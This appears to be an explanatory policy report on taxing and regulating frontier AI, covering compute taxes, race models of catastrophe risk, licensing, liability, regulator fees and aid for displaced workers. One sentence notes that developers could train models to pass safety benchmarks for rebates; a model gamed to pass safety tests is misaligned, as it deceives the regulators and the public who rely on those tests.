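In *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026) study a developer that honestly believes its product is safer than the regulator thinks it is. Suppose a model would earn $5 billion, and the regulator sees a 10% chance that it will do $100 billion of harm, while the developer sees a 1% chance. If the government taxes the developer after the fact for whatever harm occurs, the developer expects to pay $1 billion and releases the model, even though the regulator expects $10 billion of harm.

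A $10 billion tax charged in advance would stop that release, but it would not fix the developer's choices about testing. An optimistic developer expects a trial to go well and lead to large sales, so it runs the trial on too many people. To correct this, the regulator would have to adjust the tax to the developer's beliefs, and the developer could lower its bill by pretending to be more worried than it is.

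Guerreiro and colleagues propose instead that the regulator first decide whether the developer may release the model or must test it on a limited group. After a test, the regulator would approve the model or withdraw it. Anthropic did something similar voluntarily in April 2026, when it limited access to its Claude Mythos model to learn about the risks before a wider release.

The recommendation holds only if the regulator's beliefs are the right standard and tests reveal the danger while a release can still be reversed. It also covers only release. If a model could do irreversible harm during training or inside the company, approval before release would come too late.

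### What a tax does to a race

Frontier developers, the companies with the most capable models, also compete with one another. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three of them racing from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. At full speed, each uses half its computing power to make models more capable, and they finish in 18 months. Gan takes the main numbers from judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and presents them as a scenario rather than an estimate.

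The three developers go too fast for two reasons. Each considers only a third of the danger it adds, since a catastrophe would ruin all three, and each wants the commercial rewards of leading. A corrective tax addresses the first reason. The second column below uses the AI Futures Project's 75% risk of catastrophe. The third uses a lower starting risk, and its middle two figures are calculated from the shares of the reduction that Gan reports.

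| Situation | Chance of catastrophe, high-risk case | Lower-risk case |
|---|---|---|
| Developers race | 75% | 25% |
| Each counts all the danger it adds | 33% | 8% |
| Speed no longer helps win the prize | 12% | 10% |
| One binding rule sets the pace for all | 6% | 4% |

A corrective tax works well in Gan's analysis, especially in the lower-risk case, where it achieves most of what a binding rule would. It might work even better in practice, because Gan counts only the developers' own losses from a catastrophe, and a proper tax would also charge them for the public's losses. However, the size of the tax is a problem.

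Doubling the computing used for research less than doubles the speed of research, and Gan assumes the supply of computing doubles every six months. Halving the computing used for research therefore delays the end of the race by only about four months. The next table applies Gan's results to a tax on that computing, assuming developers keep their total spending, including the tax, the same. A 100% tax then halves the computing they buy.

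| Tax on computing for research | Share of computing used | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 100% | 25% | 22 months | 66% |
| 400% | 10% | 28 months | 52% |
| 900% | 5% | 33 months | 40% |

A 10% tax would delay the end of the race by about 16 days. Developers in a close race might also cut back less than the table assumes, so the rates would have to be higher still.

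A higher price for computing may not make each developer more careful. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who divide their computing between performance and safety. Let α be the percentage gain in safety when 1% more computing is used for it, and β the same for performance. Let θ be the percentage loss of safety when performance rises by 1%. If the developers are alike, a higher price reduces the risk of disaster only when θ is greater than α/β.

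If α and β are both 0.5 and a tax makes a developer halve both kinds of computing, the effect depends on θ. When θ is 1.5, weaker models make safety so much easier that the odds of avoiding disaster improve by 19%. When θ is 0.5, the loss of safety work matters more, and the odds worsen by 16%. Researchers know much less about how safety improves with computing than about how performance does, so a government can't be sure which case applies.

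### Would developers pay and carry on?

The leading developers could afford a moderate tax. A 10% tax on Anthropic's computing commitments of about $895 billion would come to nearly $90 billion, spread over several years. A company that expects to dominate the industry might pay that and continue. Faivre and Cen acknowledge that firms may treat a tax as a fee.

Payment can also weaken a sense of obligation. In *A Fine Is a Price* (2000), Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini studied day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, some of which began fining parents who collected their children late. The number of late parents at those centres roughly doubled, and it stayed high after the fine was dropped. Many parents had apparently felt bad about keeping the staff waiting, and the fine turned lateness into something they could buy. An AI company could similarly answer its critics by pointing to the tax it had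 paid. But the fine was only about $3, so the study does not show that people would ignore a large charge.

A tax on computing power whose rate rises with the size of a training run would make the largest runs much more expensive while sparing small developers. But the tax would weaken as training methods improve. If developers find a way to train an equally dangerous model with half the computing power, a proportional tax falls by half, a tax that rises with the square of computing power falls by three quarters, and a steeper one could almost disappear. The government would have to keep revising the rates. Developers would also have reason to keep their runs just below each threshold where the rate rises.

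The other drawback of a rising rate is that it falls hardest on the leader. Jensen and colleagues find that narrowing the gap between rivals can make both cut corners on safety when safety and performance conflict. They also find that a large enough subsidy for one developer makes disaster very unlikely, because that developer can win while spending heavily on safety. Gan likewise finds that the chance of catastrophe is higher with more competitors, at 53% with two developers and 81% with four. Both results suggest caution about taxing only the leader, though neither is a good reason to create a monopoly, which would bring other dangers.

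Rebates for safe developers would let a company lower its bill without training less. Faivre and Cen mention credits for firms that meet safety benchmarks, although developers could train models to pass the test, as in the earlier fraud example. A government could instead exempt computing spent on safety research, which would prevent the harm in the second of Jensen and colleagues' cases. However, some research serves both safety and capabilities. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan points out that cloud companies can tell training from inference, but that safety research is harder to distinguish from work on capabilities.

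Developers could also train abroad. A country could respond by taxing models when they go on sale there, wherever they were trained, but this would not reach a foreign developer that does not sell there. Gan's model gives a rough idea of how much less a rule achieves when it covers only some developers. If one of the three developers slows to the safest pace and the others respond as they like, the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, which is about a quarter of the reduction from a rule that binds all three.

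### Licences, liability and limits on speed

| Policy | What it sets | What remains uncertain | What the government has to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tax | Price of computing | How much developers train | Amount of computing |
| Limit on computing | Size of training runs | Cost to developers | Where danger begins |
| Licence after testing | Which models go on sale | Harm before release | Whether tests reveal the danger |
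| Liability | Who pays for harm | Whether they can pay | Who caused the harm |
| Risk ceiling | Chance of catastrophe per month | Length of the delay | The risk itself |

Only a handful of companies can train the most capable models, so a government can examine each one individually. That makes licensing more practical than it would be for most taxed activities. Carbon taxes, by contrast, are attractive partly because a government can't negotiate with millions of drivers.

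An advantage of liability is that nobody needs to estimate the harm before it happens. The economist Joshua Gans finds that it works better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. But liability is poorly suited to catastrophes, because a developer can't pay more than it owns, and after the worst outcomes there may be no court to order payment. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Rebelo, Teles and Guerreiro, 2023), an earlier version of Guerreiro and colleagues' work, found that neither liability nor regulatory approval was enough by itself. It found that combining mandatory testing with liability worked when tests were cheap, even if the developer could not pay for all the harm.

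Other proposals of 2026 would control the pace of development directly. The AI Futures Project lists four options: a temporary pause, minimum shares of computing for customers and safety research, a delay before developers use new models for their own research, and a ceiling on each company's risk of catastrophe, such as 1% a month. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies Weitzman's reasoning to them. Minimum shares of computing fix when new capabilities arrive but leave the risk uncertain, a ceiling fixes the risk but leaves the timing uncertain, and a tax leaves both uncertain.

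The ceiling on risk comes closest to what the public wants, but a regulator would have to measure the risk, which nobody can yet do reliably. Developers could also take a long time to meet the ceiling. Without further safety research, the most advanced model in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the ceiling allows. Even if a developer put all its computing power into that research, it would need at least 17 months to meet the ceiling.

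Foreign competition limits how long a country can wait. The AI Futures Project estimates that if the leading country stopped, its closest rival would catch up in roughly a year. In Gan's model of the race, if the delay can be at most 12 months, the best shared pace still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. Under the spending assumption above, a tax would have to be about 550% to produce that pace.

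The US government has so far chosen a voluntary approach. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to internal safety controls and independent audits. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development, so Gan concludes that each developer still gains as much from going faster as it did before.

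The AI Futures Project proposes requiring developers to devote minimum shares of their computing power to customers and safety research. In its example, at least 70% goes to customers and at least 25% to safety research, which leaves at most 5% for making models more capable. A tax would need a rate of about 900% to push developers down to that share, and the government would find out only afterwards whether the tax had worked.

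## Can an AI tax pay for oversight?

Licensing and mandatory testing, the main alternatives to a compute tax, need expert staff, and a very small charge on AI sales could pay for them. A 0.1% levy on $50 billion of annual revenue would raise $50 million, five times the current budget of the US government's AI testing centre. A fee set to match the regulator's costs would suit this purpose better than a token tax, and a New York law that takes effect in January 2027 includes such a fee. These fees have raised money reliably in other industries, but some of the regulators they funded became too accommodating to the companies they regulated.

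### What oversight costs

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests advanced models. It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. That is about half a percent of its parent agency's budget of $1.85 billion, a figure given in a letter from House members published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026).

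A pending bill, H.R. 9363, would give CAISI $20 million a year. Its sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will eventually need closer to $100 million. Obernolte proposed that amount in a committee amendment but withdrew it because it wasn't yet possible to know exactly what CAISI would need.

Britain spends much more. Its technology ministry, DSIT, plans to give the AI Security Institute £60 million (roughly $80 million) a year until 2029/30. The European Commission's AI Office, which enforces much of the EU's AI Act, has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its safety unit, according to Pisonero Hernández in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. If each employee costs €200,000 a year, including overheads and computing, which is only a guess, the office costs €28 million (about $33 million) a year.

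The table shows what share of AI revenue would cover these budgets. The last column assumes $150 billion of revenue. That is plausible for the whole industry, since Anthropic alone would take in about $68 billion a year at its third-quarter rate.

| Budget to cover | Amount | Share of $50 billion | Share of $150 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI in 2026 | $10 million | 0.02% | 0.007% |
| CAISI at Obernolte's figure | $100 million | 0.2% | 0.07% |
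| All three bodies today | $123 million | 0.25% | 0.08% |
| Ten times all three | $1.23 billion | 2.5% | 0.8% |

The 3% starting rate on AI revenue in Greg Casar's bill would raise more than ten times today's spending on oversight. But a small country that taxed only its own market would need a higher rate. If British customers supplied 5% of the $150 billion in AI revenue, it would take a tax of about 1.1% on their AI spending to fund the AI Security Institute. Testing a model costs about the same whether a country has 5 million people or 300 million, so small countries have good reason to share the work.

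### A tax, an earmarked tax or a fee

Suppose a government wants to spend $100 million a year on inspecting AI developers, and the industry's annual sales are $50 billion. A 3% tax on those sales would raise $1.5 billion. If the money goes into the general budget, the inspectors have to compete for it with every other programme. The legislature could collect $1.5 billion and still give them only $10 million.

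If the law earmarked the money, one fifteenth of the $1.5 billion, or $100 million, would cover the inspectors, and the rest could go to displaced workers. But the inspectors' funding would rise and fall with AI sales, whether or not their workload did.

A regulatory fee is instead set to cover the regulator's costs. Suppose the regulator needs $100 million, and the law divides that bill among the companies the regulator supervises. If those companies have $50 billion in sales, the average rate is 0.2%. If their sales triple and the regulator's costs stay the same, the rate falls to about 0.07%. The fee would raise no money for other purposes.

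Faivre and Cen argue that a tax on the AI sector would create "a steady source of revenue" for oversight. A fee should be steadier than a tax, because the total depends on the regulator's budget, not the industry's sales. It is also easier to defend to the companies, which can see what they are paying for.

### What drug companies got for their money

The best-studied example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which since 1992 has charged drug companies for reviewing their products. A company applying to sell a new drug in fiscal 2026 paid about $4.7 million. Fees from all industries now supply nearly half of the FDA's budget and about two thirds of what it spends on human drugs.

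Drug companies accepted the fees because they wanted faster decisions. Every five years the FDA negotiates its commitments with the industry, and Congress then renews the fees. The main commitment is to decide on most applications by a deadline. The US Government Accountability Office (2002), in *Food and Drug Administration*, found that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from about 27 months in 1993 to about 14 months in 2001.

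Researchers disagree about whether faster approval made drugs less safe. The same report found that the share of new drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons rose only slightly, from 3.1% of those approved between 1985 and 1992 to 3.5% of those approved in the next eight years. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson et al., 2008) estimated that quicker access saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, and that unsafe drugs led to the loss of at most 56,000.

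*Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) is less reassuring. It compared drugs that the FDA approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs it approved at other times. The odds of a later safety withdrawal were 5.5 times as high for the drugs approved just before a deadline. Few drugs are ever withdrawn, so the estimate is imprecise (from 1.3 to 28 times), and FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the finding is right, the problem was the deadline the industry had negotiated, not the payment itself.

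AI developers would have even more reason to want quick decisions, since they now release models every few weeks. If Congress required approval before release, they might well offer generous fees in return for a 30-day limit on reviews. A legislature that accepted the offer should at least let the regulator extend the deadline when a test reveals something worrying.

The FDA's experience also shows why the law should not restrict too tightly what the fees can pay for. Until 2002, the FDA could not spend drug fees on monitoring medicines already on sale. An AI regulator with the same restriction could use its fees to test a model before release but would need other money to investigate incidents afterward.

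Tobacco fees are flawed in a different way, because the law fixes both their total and the kinds of product whose makers must pay. The fees cover the whole budget of the FDA's tobacco centre, but the total has been $712 million a year since fiscal 2019, so inflation has already removed about a fifth of its value. E-cigarettes are not on the list of products, so cigarette companies pay for much of the work on a product that competes with theirs. An AI law that named only chatbots, for example, could soon leave chatbot makers paying for the oversight of agents or robots.

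### Reactors and banks

Congress requires the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission to recover most of its budget of more than $900 million from the companies it licenses. The owner of each operating reactor pays more than $5 million a year in fees. Companies seeking a licence also pay a standard rate of a little over $300 an hour for staff time, so a review that takes 20,000 staff hours costs more than $6 million.

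Hourly billing makes companies pay for the work they cause, but it discourages them from asking the regulator for advice and is hardest on newcomers with no reactor in operation. Congress responded in 2024 by cutting the rate roughly in half for applicants with advanced reactor designs. For AI, charging each developer an annual share of the regulator's costs looks better than hourly billing, because a developer that notices something odd in a model should be able to call the regulator without being billed for the time.

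Britain's Financial Conduct Authority collects nearly £800 million in annual charges from the firms it supervises and takes nothing from the general budget. In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission collects fees on share trades, but Congress still decides each year how much it may spend. Fees can therefore relieve taxpayers without giving the regulator a secure budget.

### Europe's fees on online platforms

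The closest precedent for charging AI developers is the EU's fee on very large online platforms and search engines, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under the Digital Services Act, the European Commission estimates what supervision will cost and divides the amount among the companies, mostly by number of users. It charged a total of about €45 million for 2023, the first year.

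No company has to pay more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income. Meta's 2022 profit was $23.2 billion, so the most it could owe was about $11.6 million. A company that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has, and the other companies have to make up the difference. Meta complained about this. The same rule would work badly for AI, because loss-making developers such as Anthropic might owe nothing.

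Meta and TikTok challenged the fee in court. On 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their fees for 2023, because the Commission had put its method for counting users in those decisions when the law required a delegated act, to which the European Parliament and national governments can object. The court didn't strike down the fee itself, and it left the decisions in force for up to twelve months so that the Commission could correct the mistake. The Commission said it would adopt the method in a delegated act and then issue new decisions.

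Under Britain's Online Safety Act, the communications regulator Ofcom recovers its costs through fees based on revenue. The fees apply to services with at least £250 million of worldwide revenue from the activities Ofcom regulates, unless their revenue in Britain is under £10 million. Ofcom initially estimated the fee at 0.02% to 0.03% of that worldwide revenue. At 0.025%, a company with Anthropic's revenue would owe about $17 million a year, more than CAISI's whole budget, even if it was losing money.

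A new regulator has to hire people before it can collect any money. The government therefore let Ofcom pay for its early work out of radio licence fees, and Ofcom can recover that money from online companies later.

### New York's fee and the bills in Congress

New York is the first place to apply this approach to advanced AI. Its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act requires developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Governor Kathy Hochul has signed amendments that take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Developers will pay for a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services that will administer the law.

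Under the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, the fee applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue of over $500 million in the previous year. The department will divide all direct and indirect costs of running the law among them in "pro rata shares". A developer that has not paid its share may not develop, deploy or operate such a model in New York. This ban is a much bigger threat than the fines for most other violations, which are at most $1 million for the first and $3 million for each later one.

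The law doesn't define "pro rata", so the department will have to choose a formula. Suppose the office costs $10 million and five developers owe a share. If they split the cost equally, each pays $2 million, which is 0.4% of revenue for a developer that takes in $500 million and 0.003% for one of Anthropic's size. If they split it by revenue, and the five take in $150 billion between them, the smaller developer pays about $33,000 and Anthropic about $4.5 million, which is fairer to small developers. After the EU judgments, the department would be wise to set the formula by regulation before sending any bills.

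Neither California's similar law nor earlier versions of New York's included such a charge, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. New York's office will probably be cheap to run because its main duties are to receive reports, review incidents and publish an annual summary. The law doesn't require the office to test models, which is the expensive part of oversight.

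The only comparable charge proposed in Congress is much narrower. The July 2026 version of *The FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026) would require large developers to register with a new Commerce Department official and pay a fee that covers only the cost of keeping the register. Taxpayers would still pay for writing rules, reviewing incidents and issuing emergency orders, which would cost far more. A developer that failed to pay the fee would owe $10,000 a day.

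The bill has a better test of which developers count as large. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Trahan, the threshold is $50 million of revenue and at least $1 billion spent on developing AI over three years. New York's test uses only revenue, so a developer could spend billions of its investors' money on a dangerous model and pay nothing until it had sales. The FRONTIER Act would also miss a developer with no revenue.

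Representative Lori Trahan has since revised the bill. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the new version with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from three House members. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, but they differ on who does the testing.

| Proposal | Who tests the models | Who would pay |
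|---|---|---|
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers, with outside help if they choose | Developers pay for the state's office |
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed private verifiers | Developers hire the verifiers; in the July text, fees pay only for the register |
| MONITOR Act | Private verifiers | Probably developers |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside the companies | Not settled |

The SAFE AI Act would need the most public money. In their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), the sponsors promise strong government oversight but don't mention how to fund it. If the government placed 20 evaluators in each of five companies, at $500,000 per evaluator for pay, security and computing, the cost would be $50 million a year, and CAISI's present budget would cover one company.

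### Would the money add anything?

When a program gets a new source of money, legislatures often cut its existing funding. Many American states reserve lottery profits for schools, and Evans and Zhang (2007), in *The Impact of Earmarked Lottery Revenue on K–12 Educational Expenditures*, estimated that each dollar reserved raised school spending by only 50 to 70 cents, because states cut other school funding.

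This matters less for CAISI than for its British counterpart. If a fee brought CAISI $100 million and Congress withdrew the $10 million it now provides, the centre would still have ten times as much as before. In Britain, a £60 million fee could replace the ministry's £60 million, which would spare taxpayers the cost but pay for no additional testing.

The FDA's drug fees have a safeguard against this. The agency may collect them only if Congress also appropriates a minimum amount that rises with inflation. A similar rule for CAISI could set the minimum at $10 million. The FDA also had to keep its own spending on drug review above a minimum. The Government Accountability Office found that, as a result, the agency cut staff in other programmes when appropriations didn't keep up with pay rises. An AI centre inside a larger agency could cause similar cuts to that agency's other programmes.

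Congress can also divert the fees to other purposes, as it did with about $1 billion in US patent office fees between the early 1990s and 2011. The surest protection is to let the regulator spend its fees without an annual vote, as US bank regulators do. This gives elected politicians less control, so a legislature might reasonably insist on a cap and a review every few years.

### When sales fall or a company leaves

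If AI revenue fell by 40%, a regulator funded by a fixed percentage of that revenue would receive 40% less, and developers short of cash might be cutting their own safety staff at the same time. If the fee were instead set to cover the regulator's costs, the regulator would charge each company a higher rate to collect the same total.

Funding a regulator through industry fees works only while enough companies share the cost. Thirteen American reactors closed between 2013 and 2022, and the owners of the rest faced higher fees to cover the lost payments. In 2018 Congress limited the annual fee per reactor. AI has far fewer companies to charge. If five developers shared the cost equally and one left, the others' fees would rise by a quarter, and a merger could have a similar effect. A reserve worth a year's spending, built up while the industry is growing, would give the regulator time to adjust.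 A $100 million reserve would cost the industry a one-time 0.2% of $50 billion in sales.

### When the regulator needs the company

A regulator may be lenient with the companies that fund it. The US Office of Thrift Supervision, which oversaw savings banks, got 12% to 15% of its revenue from a single bank, Washington Mutual. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* (Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, 2011) found that examiners had identified more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years, but the agency did not force it to improve its lending. Washington Mutual failed in September 2008, the largest bank failure in American history, and Congress later abolished the agency.

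The fees were probably only part of the reason, since many regulators misjudged mortgage lending in those years. But the agency had a particular incentive to be accommodating, because banks could choose their regulator. In 2007 the mortgage lender Countrywide switched from another federal regulator to the Office of Thrift Supervision and began paying its fees there instead.

An AI regulator would depend on its largest payer even more. If the industry's revenue is $150 billion and fees are proportional to revenue, Anthropic would supply about 45% of the budget. A developer can threaten to keep its models out of a country, though it can't pick a different national regulator the way a bank could.

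A regulator funded by an AI tax is less likely to favor the industry if strict decisions don't reduce its revenue. The law can fix the total revenue in advance and make the fee due whether or not the regulator approves a model. If one developer stops operating, the others or a reserve can cover its share. The legislature can also set the regulator's targets itself, instead of adopting terms the regulator has negotiated with the industry, as happens with drug fees.

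Bills that rely on private verifiers carry a greater risk, because the company being checked chooses and pays its verifier. The White House has also set a deadline of 31 December 2026 for leading developers to hire outside safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a developer may not make an auditor's payment depend on the results. That rules out the most blatant financial pressure, but an auditor who writes a harsh report can still lose next year's contract. The bill would also have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether verifiers are independent of the industry.

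*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo et al., 2013) describes an experiment in Gujarat, India, that suggests a stronger remedy. Factories there normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the state regulator, working with the researchers, instead assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the auditors' measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the standard, and the factories cut their pollution.

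Paying for oversight is perhaps the most useful purpose for an AI levy. Developers would pay into a pool, and the regulator would assign the verifiers and pay them from it. This need not cost the industry more than if each developer hired its own verifier. However, judging an AI model is harder than reading a pollution meter, and there are too few qualified verifiers for the regulator to assign them entirely at random.

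### Staff and legal powers

AI regulators lack experts as well as money. At the hearing where Obernolte asked for more money, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that CAISI needed resources but that it was hard to recruit people who could easily earn more in the private sector. A budget of $100 million would pay 200 experts $500,000 each for a year, but that many might not take the jobs, especially if civil-service pay scales keep their salaries well below that level.

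Congress already lets bank regulators set their own pay, and since 2016 it has let the FDA pay scientists above the usual government scale. A fee for AI oversight would achieve much more if the law creating it also gave the regulator similar freedom over pay.

Hiring can be slow, as it has been in Europe. The AI Office's two units for compliance and the most advanced models have 71 staff between them, and the Commission expects about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* (2026). A report by the think tank Pour Demain, cited in Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models alone.

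Since August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents, get access to models, order changes and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). CAISI, by contrast, tests models by agreement with their developers. It takes no money from them, but it can still be reluctant to offend them because they could stop cooperating. A fee would not change that unless the law also made access compulsory.

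The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposal for CAISI to check models before release would be effective only if the centre had the staff and tools to keep pace with every new model. It adds that government testers could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private ones, because there are only about five leading developers.

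Congress may find it easier to fund AI oversight than to give regulators new powers. As Faivre and Cen point out, a tax bill can go through budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority in the Senate, while most other bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster. But Senate rules generally keep provisions out of reconciliation if they affect the budget only incidentally. A party with a narrow majority could therefore tax AI companies and give CAISI $100 million, but it would probably need votes from the other party to let CAISI inspect a model without the developer's consent.

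## Can the revenue make up for the harms AI causes?

The taxes now before Congress would raise a few billion dollars a year. That could fund a public job for a year for everyone whose employer blamed AI for laying them off in 2025, but if AI displaced a million workers, it would cover only about one in ten. Compensating people near data centres for higher electricity bills would be easier than compensating creators for the use of their work, because utilities meter electricity, while nobody can measure how much one novel contributed to a model.

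### A few billion dollars a year

Epoch AI, a research group, cites an estimate that the generative AI industry was earning about $175 billion a year in June 2026, after removing double counting. A tax on those sales at Greg Casar's starting rates of 2% and 3% would raise $3.5 billion or $5.25 billion a year. The estimate covers the whole world, so the tax would raise half as much if it reached only sales to Americans and those made up half the total.

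Sales are also growing quickly. Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $68 billion in the third quarter, and by November the company reported $81 billion, as Ehsan (2026) notes in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped to an $81 Billion*. A 3% tax on Anthropic alone would raise $2 billion a year on the first figure and $2.4 billion on the second.

How much a tax would raise depends more on how AI revenue is defined than on whether the rate is 2% or 3%. *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue* compares four widely quoted figures for 2025. The lowest is $37 billion, for generative AI bought by American businesses, and the highest is $1.478 trillion, for all AI spending worldwide. A 3% tax would raise about $1.1 billion on the lowest figure and $44 billion on the highest.

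At its maximum rate, Mark Cuban's tax would have raised up to $9 billion a year, based on ranbeer's estimate of token use in late 2025. That is roughly 7% to 9% of the $100 billion to $135 billion a year that companies selling AI were then taking in, according to *Reconciling Enterprise AI Revenue*, and two to three times Casar's starting rate. Token use has probably grown a lot since then.

| Tax | Base | Yearly revenue | Share of US payroll taxes |
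|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of AI revenue | $175 billion | $3.5 billion | 0.19% |
| 3% of AI revenue | $175 billion | $5.25 billion | 0.29% |
| 50 cents per million tokens | 18 quadrillion tokens | $9 billion | 0.5% |
| 1 cent per kilowatt-hour | 176 billion kilowatt-hours | $1.76 billion | 0.1% |

The last column uses the Congressional Budget Office's estimate, reported by Bloomberg Government, that payroll taxes will bring in $1.8 trillion in 2026. That is $4.9 billion a day, so a 3% tax on AI revenue would raise in a year what payroll taxes raise in about 26 hours.

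None of these taxes could replace payroll taxes if work disappeared on a large scale. Bloomberg Government cites a report by the Windfall Trust, a non-profit, which found that job losses could, in the worst case, cut tax revenue in developed countries by 15%. If US payroll taxes fell by that much, the government would lose $270 billion a year, more than the AI industry's entire revenue.

### What displaced workers would need

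The cost of helping a million people depends on what the government promises them. Unemployment benefit of $500 a week, roughly the American average, costs $13,000 per person over the usual maximum of 26 weeks. A public job costs much more. According to PRIA, Casar's bill would require funded jobs to offer at least 30 hours a week, health insurance comparable to a federal employee's and 12 weeks of paid leave. At $20 an hour, the wages come to $31,200 a year. Health insurance would add about $9,300 and the employer's payroll tax $2,400. Supervision and materials might bring the total to $50,000 a year.

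| Help for one million people | Cost per person | Total | Tax rate needed on $175 billion of AI revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 weeks of unemployment benefit | $13,000 | $13 billion | 7% |
| A public job for one year | $50,000 | $50 billion | 29% |
| A year's lost salary of $60,000 | $60,000 | $60 billion | 34% |

At 3%, the tax would fund about 105,000 of these jobs. AI revenue would have to reach $1.67 trillion for the tax to fund a million. If sales doubled every year, that would take a little over three years, so the tax could eventually pay for a large programme, but AI might have displaced far more people by then.

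Much of the difficulty is that AI costs far less than the people it replaces. Suppose a firm replaces a worker earning $80,000 a year with AI that costs $20,000 a year. The 3% tax on that AI would raise $600 a year. The worker and the firm had been paying about $12,200 a year in payroll taxes, so the AI tax would replace only about a twentieth of the lost revenue, even before counting the cost of a new job for the worker. The rest of the money would have to come from taxing AI that displaced nobody.

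The revenue compares better with the job losses that employers have reported so far. Of the more than 1.1 million job cuts announced in 2025, employers attributed 54,694 to AI, according to the Office of Rep. Valerie Foushee (2026). Giving each of those workers a public job for a year would cost $2.7 billion, about half of what the 3% tax would raise.

That count is a poor basis for deciding who gets help. A company may blame AI for layoffs because that sounds better to investors than falling sales, or it may not mention AI, to avoid bad publicity. One proposal would require employers to estimate in good faith what percentage of job losses is due to AI, in the notices they must send before a mass layoff (Fisher Phillips' *Congress Proposes First Comprehensive Federal AI Framework*). Workers would want a high estimate if it determined their benefits, while employers taxed on the estimate would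 want a low one. The notices would also leave out graduates who were never hired, because they cover only layoffs.

The *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* (2026), introduced in the U.S. Senate by Mark Warner, would not require workers to show that AI was the main cause of a job loss. The Labor Department would look at unemployment claims, wages and hiring in an occupation or region, and give priority to the people most affected, including recent graduates and workers whose hours had been cut. Some of the money would go to people who lost their jobs for other reasons. That seems a reasonable tradeoff for not making unemployed workers prove why their employers let them go.

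For decades the US government provided retraining and extended benefits to workers who had lost their jobs to imports, and the results offer some hope that revenue from AI taxes would help. The economist Benjamin Hyman compared applicants whose cases happened to go to lenient investigators with those who got strict ones, and found that approved workers earned about $50,000 more over the following ten years. But the yearly gain had faded by the end of that period. A public job at $31,200 would also make up for only part of the loss, since it would pay a paralegal who had earned $60,000 about half the old salary.

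### A tax rate tied to unemployment

Casar's tax rates start low and rise with unemployment, so the tax is partly meant as insurance. *Tax AI to Create Jobs* (Casar, 2026), an op-ed published before the bill, argues that revenue should grow as AI use and layoffs grow. A tax on sales also brings in money while AI companies are still making losses, unlike a tax on profits.

Casar's tax collects most of its money during a disaster, when the need is greatest but the companies may be least able to pay. Ordinary insurance collects premiums beforehand. If a recession cut AI revenue by 20%, the tax rate would have to rise from 3% to 3.75% to raise the same amount. The need would also grow much faster than a tolerable tax rate could. The US labour force is about 170 million people, so a two-point rise in unemployment puts 3.4 million more out of work. Public jobs for all of them would cost $170 billion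 a year, nearly as much as the industry earns.

The tax's trigger, unemployment, is also a poor match for the risk from AI, because it can rise for other reasons. In April 2020 the pandemic pushed unemployment above 14%, and a formula like Casar's would have sharply raised the tax on AI. The Treasury could have suspended the tax, since the bill allows that in an extraordinary national emergency, but the jobs programme would then have lost its income just as millions of people needed it.

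The broad trigger helps workers, who need support whatever caused the layoff. A better design might tie the spending, but not the tax rate, to unemployment. Senator Brian Schatz has proposed an automatic federal response when unemployment stays above 5.5% for two consecutive quarters, according to Stocktwits' *AI Tax Coming?*. A government could collect a steady 3% in good years, keep most of it in reserve and spend it when unemployment met such a trigger. At today's sales, this would build up about $52 billion before interest over ten years, enough to employ a million people for a year. To spend more, the government would have to borrow or use general taxes, as it does in any deep recession.

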